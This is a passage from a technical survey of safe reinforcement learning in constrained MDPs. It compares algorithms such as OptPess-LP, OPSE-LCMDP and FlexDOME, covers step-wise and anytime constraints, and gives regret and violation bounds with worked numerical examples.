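Suppose the limit in the two-action example is lowered to 0.4, and the learner knows that one action has cost 1 and the other has cost 0, but not which. A policy that plays the left-hand action with probability $x$ has expected cost $x$ if that action has cost 1 and $1-x$ otherwise. The larger of these is at least 0.5, so every policy exceeds the limit by at least 0.1 in one of the two cases. Even if the algorithm picks its first policy at random, the probabilities of an unsafe first episode in the two cases add up to at least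 1, so one of them is at least 1/2. Therefore no algorithm can guarantee zero violation with 95% probability in both cases.

The Slater gap is 0.4 in both cases, so knowing it does not help the learner, which needs to know a safe policy. At the original limit of 0.5, playing both actions equally often is safe either way, but only because the learner knows that just one action is costly. In problems with several steps, knowing all the costs is not enough either, because a policy's expected cost also depends on the unknown transitions.

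The learner cannot achieve zero violation here, but it can easily keep its total violation to a constant. It can play both actions equally often for one episode, which exceeds the limit by 0.1, and observe the cost of the action it took. It can then stay within the limit in every later episode.

A known policy $\pi^0$ with cost $c^0 < \alpha$ solves the problem of the first episode, and its slack $\Delta = \alpha - c^0$ makes exploration possible. No policy costs more than $H$, so the learner can follow any untested policy with probability $\gamma$, and $\pi^0$ otherwise, without exceeding the limit as long as

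$$\gamma H + (1-\gamma)c^0 \le \alpha, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \gamma \le \frac{\Delta}{H-c^0}.$$

With $H = 5$, $\alpha = 1$ and $c^0 = 0$, the learner can play an arbitrary policy with probability $1/5$. If $\pi^0$ met the limit exactly, this probability would be zero.

### OptPess-LP: planning inside a set of safe policies

Liu and colleagues built OptPess-LP on this assumption. Their comparison lists one earlier algorithm with zero violation, C-UCRL by Zheng and Ratliff, which has regret of order $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ steps and requires known transitions. OptPess-LP learns the transitions and has regret of order $\sqrt K$.

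Before each episode, the learner raises both its average costs and its average rewards:

$$d^+ = \bar d + (1+HS)\beta, \qquad r^+ = \bar r + (1+HS)\Big(1+\frac{4H}{\Delta}\Big)\beta, \qquad \beta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(16S^2AHK/\delta)}{\max(n,1)}}.$$

It is thus pessimistic about cost and very optimistic about reward. For $S = H = 5$ and $\Delta = 1$, the cost estimate rises by $26\beta$ and the reward estimate by $546\beta$. Write $U_d^\pi$ and $U_r^\pi$ for the cost and reward of a policy under these estimates and the observed transition frequencies. If $U_d^{\pi^0}$ is at least $(\alpha + c^0)/2$, halfway between the known policy's true cost and the limit, the learner plays $\pi^0$. Otherwise it solves a linear program with order $SAH$ variables,

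$$\max_\pi U_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_d^\pi \le \alpha,$$

and plays the solution.

When all estimates lie within their margins of error, $d^+$ exceeds the true cost by at least $HS\beta$ in every state and for every action. Errors in the transition frequencies can lower the forecast of future cost by at most $HS\beta$, since there are $S$ next states and the true future cost is at most $H$. Summing these differences over the episode with the value difference lemma gives $U_d^\pi \ge V_d^\pi$ for all policies at once. This proves that any policy that passes the test $U_d^\pi \le \alpha$ is safe, and $\pi^0$ is safe by assumption.

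### How the reward bonus pays for caution

The proof for OptCMDP requires the best safe policy $\pi^\star$ to be among the planner's options. Under raised costs, $\pi^\star$ may fail the test, so Liu and colleagues replace it in the proof with a mixture that follows $\pi^\star$ with probability $\gamma$ and $\pi^0$ otherwise.

Let $w$ be the expected sum of $\beta$ over an episode under $\pi^\star$ and the observed transition frequencies, and let $z = 4(1+HS)w$. The raised cost of $\pi^\star$ is at most $\alpha + z/2$, and once the learner stops playing $\pi^0$ by default, the raised cost of $\pi^0$ is below $\alpha - \Delta/2$. The mixture passes the test if

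$$\gamma\Big(\alpha + \frac z2\Big) + (1-\gamma)\Big(\alpha - \frac\Delta2\Big) \le \alpha, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \gamma = \frac{\Delta}{\Delta+z} \text{ is small enough.}$$

The extra reward bonus lifts the forecast reward of $\pi^\star$ to at least $V^\star + Hz/\Delta$. Ignoring whatever $\pi^0$ earns, the mixture's forecast reward is therefore at least

$$\frac{\Delta}{\Delta+z}\Big(V^\star + \frac{Hz}{\Delta}\Big) = \frac{\Delta V^\star + Hz}{\Delta + z} \ge V^\star,$$

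because $V^\star \le H$. Some ordinary policy has the same forecasts as the mixture, and the program's solution does at least as well, so its forecast reward is also at least $V^\star$. The reward lost in an episode is then at most the error in that forecast. These errors add up as they do for OptCMDP, but with the larger bonus.

Theorem 3.1 of the paper states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, no episode exceeds the limit and

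$$R_K = \tilde O\Big(\frac{H^3}{\Delta}\sqrt{S^3AK} + \frac{H^5S^3A}{\min\{\Delta,\Delta^2\}}\Big).$$

The leading term of the regret bound is the same as for OptPess-PrimalDual, which only keeps the signed total violation bounded. Signed and positive-part regret are equal here because no safe policy has a higher value than the best safe one.

The term without $K$ comes from the episodes in which the learner plays $\pi^0$ because its estimates for $\pi^0$ are still too uncertain. Assuming the averages are exact, with $S = A = H = 5$, $\Delta = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 100 million planned episodes, this phase takes about 2.1 million episodes if $\pi^0$ visits a single state and takes a single action at each step. It takes up to 25 times as long if $\pi^0$ spreads its visits over all states and actions.

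The learner can also start without knowing $c^0$. It plays $\pi^0$ until its average cost is clearly below the limit, and then uses an upper estimate that lies at most halfway between $c^0$ and $\alpha$. This at most doubles the leading term of the regret. The number of extra episodes is of order $H^2\ln(K)/\Delta^2$. (The printed bound divides by $H$ where it should multiply by $H^2$, since an episode's cost can vary between 0 and $H$.)

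Yu and colleagues later reduced the leading term to $\sqrt{S^2AH^5K}$ divided by the slack, which is a factor of $\sqrt{SH}$ smaller.

### Caution in the two-action example

Suppose again that the learner knows everything except the cost of the fast action, now with the original limit of 0.5. Where OptCMDP lowers the estimate to $1-b$, OptPess-LP raises it to $1+b$ and plays fast with probability

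$$x = \frac{0.5}{1+b}, \qquad \text{a shortfall of} \qquad 0.5 - x = \frac{0.5\,b}{1+b}.$$

With $b = 1/\sqrt n$, it plays fast with probability 0.43 in episode 100 and 0.493 in episode 10,000. It never exceeds the limit. Over the run, it earns about 140 less than the best safe policy, which is roughly what OptCMDP gains by exceeding the limit.

In this example the learner could avoid even this loss by capping its estimate at 1, the highest cost an action can have. The published algorithm has no such cap, and a cap would not help for long if the fast action had a true cost of 0.8.

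The full algorithm is much more cautious. If the learner has to estimate the rewards, costs and transitions of both actions, with $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 planned episodes, it plays slow for about the first 1,000 episodes. It then plays fast about 3% of the time, rising to 39% by the end. It earns roughly 2,800 in total, compared with 5,000 for the best safe policy.

### What "with high probability" covers

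The parameter $\delta$ applies to the whole run. With $\delta = 0.05$, at least 95% of runs contain no unsafe episode, which is a much stronger guarantee than 95% of episodes being safe. The proof requires every estimate to stay within its margin throughout the run. It bounds the probability of each failure and adds these bounds, which is why $S$, $A$, $H$ and $K$ appear inside the logarithm.

If any estimate falls outside its margin, the theorem gives no guarantee, and the learner could exceed the limit in every episode. The expected positive-part violation is therefore at most $\delta K(H-\alpha)$. For $\delta = 0.05$, $K = 10^8$, $H = 5$ and $\alpha = 1$, this bound is 20 million. Setting $\delta = 1/K$ lowers the bound to 4 and widens the margins by only 23% when $S = A = 5$, because $\delta$ appears only inside a logarithm.

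The guarantee also depends on its assumptions. If the supposedly safe policy exceeds the limit, the learner also exceeds it from the first episode, whatever $\delta$ is.

### Very many states

OptPess-LP solves a linear program whose size grows with the number of states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) removes this dependence for linear CMDPs, in which transitions, rewards and costs are linear in $d$ known features of each state-action pair. For simplicity, the paper assumes that the reward and cost weights are known. It also assumes one constraint, a finite set of actions and, again, a learner that starts with a strictly safe policy.

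OPSE-LCMDP has regret of order $\sqrt{d^5H^8K}/\xi$, where $\xi$ is the slack of the known policy. With high probability, no episode exceeds the limit. An earlier method for linear CMDPs by Ghosh and colleagues has regret of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$, but it allows violation of order $\sqrt K$ and its computing time grows like $K^H$.

Switching to multipliers would not by itself solve the computational problem. The learner has to clip its forecasts to keep them within a sensible range, and clipped forecasts are no longer linear in the occupancy measure. Strong duality depends on that linearity. OPSE-LCMDP therefore uses a price without relying on duality. For each price $\lambda$ it considers the policy

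$$\pi_h^\lambda(a \mid s) \propto \exp\Big(\frac{Q_h^r(s,a) + Q_h^\dagger(s,a) - \lambda\, Q_h^d(s,a)}{\kappa}\Big),$$

where $Q^r$ is an optimistic forecast of future reward, $Q^d$ is a pessimistic forecast of future cost, and $Q^\dagger$ is an extra bonus that offsets the caution, as the large reward bonus does in OptPess-LP. The small number $\kappa$ controls how much the policy randomises. The learner computes this policy backwards from the last step.

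In each episode, the learner first tests whether the policy for a very large Lagrange multiplier has a pessimistic cost within the limit. If that policy fails, the learner plays the known safe policy. If the policy for multiplier zero passes, the learner plays that one. Otherwise, it repeatedly halves the interval between a multiplier that fails and one that passes, then plays the policy at the passing end. Every policy it plays either passed this test or is the known safe one.

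Raising the penalty weight always lowers the expected cost when the forecasts are exact, but it may not when they are estimated, so the search may not find the lowest weight that passes. Kitamura and colleagues show that two neighbouring weights, one failing and one passing, are enough for the regret bound. They also show that the policy with a high penalty weight passes whenever the learner is sufficiently certain about the known safe policy, so the learner needs the safe policy in at most order $d^3H^4\ln(KH/\delta)/\xi^2$ episodes.

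A change in the price can change the pessimistic cost by up to order $(KH)^H$ times as much, so the search needs about $H\log_2(KH)$ halvings. For $H = 10$ and a million episodes, that is about 230 halvings, whereas $K^H$ is $10^{60}$. Each forecast uses only the next states that the learner has observed, so the computation grows with the number of past episodes and does not depend on the number of states.

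In exchange, the regret bound is much larger. For $d = H = 10$ and $\xi = 1$, its leading term is about $3.2 \times 10^6 \sqrt K$. This is a thousand times the leading term of the earlier linear method, and it exceeds the trivial bound $HK$ for the first 100 billion episodes.

### FlexDOME: a margin that covers the error in each episode

FlexDOME, the algorithm of Zuo and colleagues, does not start with a safe policy. It requires only that a strictly safe policy exists and that the learner knows the Slater gap $\xi$, or a lower bound on it. The policy update is the one from the regularised primal-dual method, and the price update adds a safety margin:

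$$\lambda_{k+1} = \big[(1-\eta_k\tau_k)\lambda_k + \eta_k\,(\hat V_d^{\pi_k} + \varepsilon_k - \alpha)\big]_{[0,\,4H/\xi]},$$

where $\hat V_d^{\pi_k}$ is an optimistic forecast of the policy's cost. The step size, regularisation and margin all shrink as learning goes on:

$$\eta_k = k^{-5/6}, \qquad \tau_k = k^{-1/6}, \qquad \varepsilon_k = \frac{18}{5}\sqrt{H^3C_B}\; k^{-1/6}\Big(\ln\frac{4SAHk}{\delta}\Big)^{1/4}.$$

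The constant $C_B$ depends on the size of the problem and on $1/\xi$.

The margins of OptPess-PrimalDual only have to offset the errors in total, whereas FlexDOME's margin has to cover the error of each episode separately. Once $k$ is large enough for the tightened problem to have a strictly safe solution, the excess satisfies

$$[v_k]_+ \le \Big[H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_k} + \frac{4H}{\xi}\tau_k - \varepsilon_k\Big]_+,$$

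where $\Phi_k$ is the distance to the solution of the regularised problem, as before. If the margin exceeds the other two terms in all later episodes, none of those episodes is unsafe, and the total stops growing.

The two-action example shows how the margin removes the bias of regularisation. Without a margin, the regularised solution for $\tau = 0.1$ exceeds the limit by 0.096. With a margin $\varepsilon$, it satisfies $x - 0.5 = \tau\lambda - \varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon = \tau$ gives $\lambda = 1$ and $x = 0.5$, the best safe policy. In practice, the margin has to be larger to also cover oscillation around the solution and estimation errors.

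The exponents follow from balancing these errors. Let $\eta_k = k^{-a}$ and $\tau_k = k^{-b}$. The influence of the starting point fades only if $a + b \le 1$, because otherwise the products $\eta_k\tau_k$ have a finite sum. Estimation errors add up to order $\sqrt k$ by episode $k$. They contribute about $k^{1/2-a}$ to the potential $\Phi_k$, and the square root of that to the excess. The bias from regularisation is of order $k^{-b}$. Both errors shrink as fast as possible when $a + b = 1$ and

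$$\frac{a - 1/2}{2} = b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac56, \quad b = \frac16.$$

The margin must therefore also shrink like $k^{-1/6}$, up to logarithms. As before, tightening the limit costs at most $H\varepsilon_k/\xi$ in reward per episode, and these losses add up to order $K^{5/6}$. Theorem 4.1 of the paper accordingly states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_K^+ = \tilde O(K^{5/6}), \qquad P_K = \tilde O(1).$$

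The notation $\tilde O(1)$ hides powers of $\ln K$, so the theorem does not guarantee that the total stays below a fixed constant for every $K$. Zuo and colleagues call the bound "near-constant".

Zuo and colleagues also prove that, with step size, regularisation and margin fixed at suitable levels for a target $\varepsilon$, the final policy after order $\varepsilon^{-4}\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ updates loses at most order $\varepsilon$ in reward and does not exceed the limit. The proof assumes a known model. The $\varepsilon^{-10}$ result of Müller and colleagues makes the same assumption but still allows the policy to exceed the limit slightly.

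### When the margin fits inside the Slater gap

The analysis only begins when the margin has shrunk to half the Slater gap. For $S = A = H = 5$, one constraint, a gap of 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the paper's formula for $C_B$ gives about 99,700, and the margin is

$$\varepsilon_k \approx 12{,}700\; k^{-1/6}\,\big(\ln(10^4 k)\big)^{1/4}.$$

| Event | Episode |
|---|---|
| Margin falls below 5, the highest possible cost of an episode | about $1.3\cdot10^{23}$ |
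| Margin falls below 1, the Slater gap | about $2.6\cdot10^{27}$ |
| Margin falls below 0.5, half the gap | about $1.8\cdot10^{29}$ |

At a billion episodes per second, reaching the last of these would take more than five trillion years. The proof assumes a violation of $H$ in every earlier episode, so the "near-constant" total includes a term of about $9\cdot10^{29}$. OptCMDP's leading term, about $280\sqrt K$ for a problem of this size, stays below that term until about $10^{55}$ episodes. The starting point of the analysis also grows like $\xi^{-9}$, so halving the gap multiplies it by about 500. The theorem describes the limit of very large $K$ and gives no useful bound on the violation in any run that could take place.

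The algorithm itself would violate the constraint far less than that, because such a large margin makes it extremely conservative. The multiplier reaches its cap of $4H/\xi = 20$ almost immediately and stays there for at least $10^{23}$ episodes. The best response to this multiplier satisfies the constraint, but it solves an ordinary MDP with a fixed penalty on cost (and a bonus for randomising), and its reward can be far below that of the best safe policy.

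In the two-action example with a known model and $\delta = 0.05$, FlexDOME starts at $x = 0.5$, then plays fast with probability 0.73 in the second episode and 0.03 in the third. After that, it plays slow almost all the time for about $2\cdot10^{15}$ episodes. Its positive-part violation over that period is 0.23, while its regret grows by about 0.5 per episode.

Zuo and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by multiplying the margin by $10^{-5}$. They used random CMDPs with 20 states, 5 actions, 5 steps and one constraint, and averaged the results over five runs. FlexDOME's violation stayed close to zero in each episode and its total levelled off, while an unregularised primal-dual method and the earlier Uniform-PAC method kept oscillating and accumulating violation. With a fixed limit, FlexDOME had slightly higher regret than the Uniform-PAC method. Without regularisation, severe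 oscillations returned despite the margin.

These results support the combination of regularisation and a small margin, but the theorem does not cover them. For a problem of this size with a gap of 1, the reduced margin is roughly 40 times smaller than the proof's allowance for regularisation bias alone.

### Finding a safe policy first

A learner that knows the Slater gap $\xi$ but no safe policy can also reach a constant total more simply. It first ignores reward and minimises cost with an optimistic algorithm. The bound on forecast errors for OptCMDP applies here too, so after $M$ episodes, a policy drawn at random from those played has an expected cost within about $\sqrt{SANH^4/M}$ of the lowest possible. Once this difference is at most $\xi/2$, the mixture of played policies is strictly safe with slack $\xi/2$. The learner can then use the mixture as $\pi^0$ in OptPess-LP and never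 exceed the limit again.

The search takes about $4SANH^4/\xi^2$ episodes. For $S = A = N = H = 5$ and a gap of 1, with constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored, it takes 312,500 episodes and incurs a violation of at most about 1.6 million. Even if the true constants were a thousand times larger, the violation would be a tiny fraction of FlexDOME's $9\cdot10^{29}$. The total violation does not depend on $K$, and regret after the search grows like $\sqrt K$ instead of $K^{5/6}$.

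Near-constant violation therefore does not, in general, require FlexDOME's weaker regret bound. Zuo and colleagues cite an algorithm by Stradi and colleagues for changing rewards that has near-constant positive-part violation and signed regret of order $\sqrt K$. When rewards are fixed, the inequality $R_K^+ \le R_K + \lambda^\star P_K$ gives a bound of order $\sqrt K$ on positive-part regret as well. FlexDOME's advantages are updates that take little computation and a guarantee for the final policy's reward.

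| | OptPess-LP | OPSE-LCMDP | FlexDOME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | strictly safe policy | strictly safe policy, features | Slater gap |
| Positive-part violation | zero | zero | near-constant |
| Growth of regret | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ | $K^{5/6}$ |
| Regret at K = 1,000,000, constants set to 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Main work per episode | linear program with order $SAH$ variables | order $H$ policy evaluations, up to logarithms | one policy evaluation |
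| Work depends on the number of states | yes | no | yes |

The first two methods can improve on a cautious policy without an unsafe episode if that policy is already in use and its constraint cost is well documented, as with a standard drug dose or an existing thermostat schedule. If no such policy exists, some violation is unavoidable, and a simulator is the obvious place to look for a cautious policy.

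## Offsetting inside an episode: expected totals, single steps and realised costs

If the positive-part total is zero, no policy had an expected cost above the limit, but individual runs may have exceeded it. In the two-action example, OptPess-LP never breaks the limit in expectation, yet it chooses the fast action in about 2,800 of the 10,000 episodes described above, and each of those runs has a cost of 1, twice the limit. Clipping at zero misses these violations because it is applied to the expected cost, which already averages over everything that can happen in an episode.

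### Cheap steps and lucky runs

Suppose an episode has 10 steps and a limit of 5 on total cost. One policy incurs a cost of 0.5 at every step, while another incurs 1 at each of the first five steps and nothing afterwards. Both meet the limit exactly, so both have a positive-part violation of zero. If the cost is the load on a motor that overheats above 0.5, the second policy may burn it out in every episode.

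Episodes with less harm can also offset episodes with more. In the two-action example, the best safe policy meets its limit of 0.5 by causing one unit of harm in half its episodes and none in the rest. Over 10,000 episodes, it causes about 5,000 units of harm, and $P_K = 0$.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where the harm varies more. An agent can go left any number of times, earning 1 and doing 1 unit of damage each time, before it goes right and ends the episode. If the expected damage may be at most 5, the best policy without memory goes left with probability 5/6 each time. A sixth of its runs do no damage, a third do more than 5 units and 2.6% do 20 or more. An agent that counts its moves could go left exactly five times and then right. It would earn the same on average and never do more than 5 units of damage,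 but a limit on the expected total doesn't favour it over the first policy.

Both kinds of offsetting disappear when the limit is zero, since non-negative costs with an expected total of zero are zero in practically every run. However, no policy can then stay strictly below the limit, so there is no Slater gap and the multiplier-based guarantees no longer hold. The guarantee for OptCMDP still holds because it does not require a gap.

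A positive limit on an expected total can at least cap a probability. If the cost counts visits to unsafe states, the chance of visiting any of them is at most the expected number of visits. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses this inequality to relate the two kinds of constraint. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that the expected-total constraint implies the probabilistic one if the cost is suitable, but that the two are not equivalent. For example, a policy that enters an unsafe area in 1% of runs and stays there for 10 steps has an expected count of 0.1. Limiting the expected count to 0.05 would rule this policy out, although its chance of entering is well under 5%.

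### Counting the excess at each step

Step-wise violation clips at every step instead of every episode. With a limit $\ell$ on the mean cost of a single action,

$$W_K = \sum_{k=1}^K \sum_{h=1}^H \big[d_h(s_h^k,a_h^k) - \ell\big]_+ ,$$

where $s_h^k$ and $a_h^k$ are the state and action that actually occurred. If the episode's limit is $\alpha = H\ell$, the expected value of $W_K$ is at least that of $P_K$, because clipping before averaging can only raise the result. The converse fails. With $\ell = 0.5$, the 10-step policy with five expensive steps has a step-wise violation of 2.5 per episode. The best policy in the two-action example accumulates about 2,500 over 10,000 episodes, from the half in which it plays fast.

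The constraint still averages over random costs because $d_h$ is a mean. An action that incurs a cost of 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise has a mean cost of 0.4 and counts as safe.

The step-wise constraint also changes which policy is best. In the two-action example, the only safe policy is to always play slow, which earns no reward, whereas the episode-level limit allows an average reward of 0.5. But the step-wise constraint makes planning easier, because it just limits which actions are permitted in each state. The problem is then an ordinary MDP with fewer actions, and backward induction finds a deterministic optimal policy.

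Drawing up the lists requires looking ahead. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, point out that a state can look harmless but leave no way to avoid danger later, as when a car has not slowed down early enough. An action is therefore safe only if its mean cost is within the limit and every state it may lead to has a safe action. Working backwards from the last step gives all the safe states and actions, which together form the safe subgraph.

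### Instance-dependent bounds from October 2026

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* covers finite problems in which the learner does not know the rewards, costs or transitions. It assumes only that some safe policy exists from the initial state. Its algorithm, SVAE, lowers each average cost by a margin of order $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ visits, then runs the backward recursion with these lowered costs and the next states it has seen so far. With high probability, the resulting candidate lists contain every safe action, along with some unsafe ones that SVAE has not yet ruled out. SVAE plays the candidate with the highest optimistic forecast of reward.

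With high probability, the step-wise violation is at most

$$W_K = \tilde O\big(H\sqrt{SAK} + S^2AH^2\big).$$

The $H\sqrt{SAK}$ term comes from states with a candidate action. The lowered cost of that action is within the limit, so its true cost exceeds the limit by at most twice the margin. Summing the margins over $HK$ visits to $SAH$ combinations gives this term. The other term comes from states without candidates. The learner can reach such a state only through a transition it has never seen, because otherwise it would already have discarded the action that led there. There are at most $S^2AH$ transitions to discover, and the rest of the episode after each discovery adds at most $H$.

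For this argument, the learner needs the set of possible next states but not their probabilities. This helps explain why the leading term is only $100\sqrt K$ for $S = A = H = 10$, compared with about $3{,}162\sqrt K$ for OptCMDP, even though the measure is stricter.

If every unsafe cost exceeds the limit by at least $\Delta_c$, the first term becomes $SAH/\Delta_c$. In the two-action example with $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 planned episodes, SVAE plays the fast action 131 times, then discards it and plays the slow action from then on. Its step-wise violation stops growing at 65.5.

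The regret, measured against the best step-wise safe policy, is at most

$$R_K = \tilde O\Big(\sigma_K\sqrt{SAH} + SH\sqrt{AH\,m_K} + S^2AH^2\Big).$$

Here $\sigma_K^2 = \min(K\,\mathrm{Var}^\star, \mathbb V_\Sigma)$ and $m_K = \min(K, \mathcal C)$, where $\mathcal C$ is a measure of difficulty. $\mathrm{Var}^\star$ is the largest variance of an episode's total reward under any safe policy. $\mathbb V_\Sigma$ sums the variance along the learner's own path before the first unsafe action of each episode. Safety constraints can reduce both by removing random branches. If every safe policy has a fixed return, $\mathrm{Var}^\star = 0$ and regret on that problem grows only like a power of $\log K$, even if unsafe policies have very noisy returns.

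The quantity $\mathcal C$ measures how hard it is to recognise unsafe actions. An action whose cost exceeds the limit by a gap $g$ contributes $1/g^2$, roughly the number of trials needed to detect the gap. An action that is unsafe only because it may lead to a dead end contributes the difficulty of recognising the dead end, divided by the probability of reaching it. Suppose an action leads with probability 0.01 to a dead end where both available actions exceed the limit by 0.1. Recognising the dead end has difficulty $100 + 100 = 200$, so the action contributes $200/0.01 = 20{,}000$. With $S = A = H = 10$, constants set to 1 and the highest possible variance ($H^2/4 = 25$), this action alone keeps the second term of the bound above the first for about 800,000 episodes.

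SVAE uses the observed variance to narrow its margins for reward but not for cost. If an action incurs zero cost in 99 plays out of 100, its observed cost and variance are both zero until the first bad outcome, so narrow margins could make an unsafe action appear safe.

The paper also proves a lower bound on regret of order $\sqrt{SAHKv} + \sqrt{SAH\min\{K,\Gamma\}}$ for problems with return variance about $v$ and difficulty of order $\Gamma$. So learning what is safe still causes regret when the variance is zero. But the proof covers only $\Gamma \le SAH/64$, where the second term is at most $SAH/8$, smaller than the fixed term $S^2AH^2$ in the upper bound. Whether regret must grow with $\mathcal C$ on harder problems, as the upper bound does, remains open.

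### Sublinear violation and no violation at all

Xiong and colleagues had already bounded $W_K$ by order $\sqrt{SHK} + S^2AH^2$ for costs that depend only on the state, and proved that the $\sqrt{SHK}$ term is unavoidable. Their leading term is smaller than SVAE's by a factor of $\sqrt{AH}$ because the learner can pool its observations of a state over all actions and steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) gives a bound of order $H\sqrt{dK}$ when transitions, rewards and costs are linear in $d$ features. It assumes that every state has a safe action at every step, so there are no dead ends.

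These learners start without a known safe action, so they break the limit at first. Avoiding violation at every step requires much more prior knowledge than knowing a single policy that is safe over the episode as a whole.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) assumes that every state has a known safe action and that the features of the available actions are star-convex, meaning that every point on the line from the safe action to any other action is also an available action. The learner can then move gradually away from what it knows to be safe. Without these intermediate actions, it may be stuck. In the paper's example, two safe actions have unrelated features, and a learner that knows only the worse one never gathers information about the better one.

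A variant of their algorithm randomises between actions instead, so it does not need star-convexity. But it limits the expected cost over that random choice, so playing fast half the time counts as safe again.

*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) identifies an error in the regret proof of Amani and colleagues. The proof used a result for learners that choose from a fixed set of actions, but here the set of permitted actions depends on the estimated costs. If the available actions are the numbers in $[0,\tfrac13]$ and $[\tfrac23,1]$ and larger actions earn more reward, a tiny change in the estimates can lower the best permitted action from 2/3 to 1/3. Such jumps cannot happen with star-convex features, and when the safe action has zero cost, the corrected bound is larger only by a factor of $\sqrt{\log(1/\ell)}$,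 or about 2.1 for $\ell = 0.01$.

Driving often violates star-convexity. For example, a car merging at a junction must either wait or accelerate, and anything in between may cause a crash. For such cases, Roknilamouki and colleagues add a first phase in which the learner tries small variations on the safe action. In a simulated merging task, the learner never broke its lane-keeping constraint, and its regret was sublinear with 2,000 episodes of this phase. A separate module blocked actions to prevent collisions, so the learner did not have to discover those dangers itself.

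Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, allow unsafe states as well as unsafe actions. Their learner starts with a known safe subgraph and knows which next states each action can lead to, but not how likely they are. They argue that knowing the possible next states is necessary. If the learner cannot rule out that an action leads to an unsafe state, it must either try the action and risk a violation or avoid it forever, even though it may be the best one.

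| Work | Step-wise violation | Assumptions about safety |
|---|---|---|
| *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* | $H\sqrt{SAK} + S^2AH^2$ | a safe policy exists |
| Xiong and colleagues | $\sqrt{SHK} + S^2AH^2$ | a safe policy exists, costs depend only on the state |
| *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* | $H\sqrt{dK}$ | a safe action exists in every state |
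| Amani and colleagues | none | known safe action in every state, star-convex features |
| Roknilamouki and colleagues | none | known safe action in every state, star-convex features or room for small variations |
| Shi and colleagues | none | known safe subgraph, known possible next states |

"None" here means none with high probability, and it still refers to mean costs.

### How far realised costs can stray

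Let $X_k$ be the cost that the agent actually incurs in episode $k$. Given the past, its mean is $V_d^{\pi_k}$, and it lies between 0 and $H$. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard bound on sums of such deviations, gives with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\sum_{k=1}^K (X_k - \alpha) \le S_K + H\sqrt{\frac{K\ln(1/\delta)}{2}} .$$

For the best safe policy in the two-action example, with 10,000 episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is 122. With 95% probability, the realised total is therefore at most 5,122, which is 2.4% above the allowance of 5,000.

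The inequality bounds only the sum, in which runs below the limit offset runs above it. For the same policy, $P_K = 0$, but the realised excess counted run by run, $\sum_k [X_k - \alpha]_+$, is about 2,500 and grows linearly with the number of runs. No learning algorithm can prevent this while approaching the best expected reward, because every run in which the agent plays fast exceeds the limit by 0.5.

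A bound on expected violation also does little to limit the cost of the worst run. With 10 steps and a limit of 0.5 on expected cost, a policy can meet the limit exactly by incurring a cost of 10 in 5% of its runs and none in the rest. Over 10,000 episodes, about 500 would reach 10, the highest possible cost.

### Why budgets suit expected totals

If the cost is money or energy drawn from a common account, only the sum matters, and the deviation of order $H\sqrt K$ is small compared with the budget. *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (Brantley, Dudík and colleagues, 2020) uses this to keep realised spending within a total budget $B$ over $K$ episodes with high probability, by having the learner plan with an expected limit slightly below $B/K$ per episode. In the two-action example with a known model and a budget of 5,000, playing fast with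 probability 0.4878 is enough to stay within the budget with 95% confidence, and it lowers the expected total reward by only 122. Brantley and colleagues also show that the best policy under the expected limit earns at least as much reward as any policy that is certain to stay within the budget, so using it as the benchmark does not favour the learner.

They accept that a learner will sometimes break constraints, and consider this tolerable when a car occasionally runs out of fuel or an advertiser exhausts a monthly budget. They call for careful review, and perhaps for data collected in advance, for drug recommendations in severe disease and for self-driving cars that could injure passengers.

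Expected totals are also convenient to compute with. Wachi and colleagues attribute much of their popularity to expected cost having the same additive form as expected reward, which is why the Lagrangian and the linear program work.

This advantage disappears when the budget must hold in every run. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require the accumulated cost to stay within the budget at every moment of every run. They prove that planning is then NP-complete even with one state and two actions. An agent that can take or skip one item at each step faces the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items under a weight limit. Linear programming fails because a small change in the budget can make the best value jump. For an action with reward 1 and cost 1, lowering the budget from 1 to 0.999 reduces the best reward from 1 to 0, whereas under a limit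 on expected cost it falls only to 0.999.

The hardness matters less when costs take only a few values. McMahan and Zhu add the cost incurred so far to the state, which turns the problem into an ordinary MDP. With 10 states, 10 steps and costs of 0 or 1, there are at most 110 combined states. McMahan later showed, in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024), that near-optimal deterministic policies can be computed efficiently both for limits on expected cost and for limits that must hold in every run.

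*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) ends an episode as soon as its realised cost exceeds the budget. McMahan and Zhu object that the agent keeps the reward it has earned up to that point, so it still has a reason to take the unsafe action.

Convenience is therefore a reason to prefer expected totals over budgets that must hold in every run, but not over step-wise limits, because a problem with step-wise limits becomes an ordinary MDP once the learner knows the safe actions. However, step-wise limits do not let the learner use more of a budget at one step and less at another, which is often the reason for setting a budget.

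## What the bounds assume, and how far they could be improved

Most of the bounds in the earlier sections become very weak when the Slater gap $\xi$ is small. Bounds for multiplier methods depend on the gap through the cap $H/\xi$ on the multiplier, and bounds for methods with safety margins depend on it through the reward lost by tightening the constraint limit.

| Algorithm | Gap in the regret bound | Gap in the violation bound | Needed in advance |
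|---|---|---|---|
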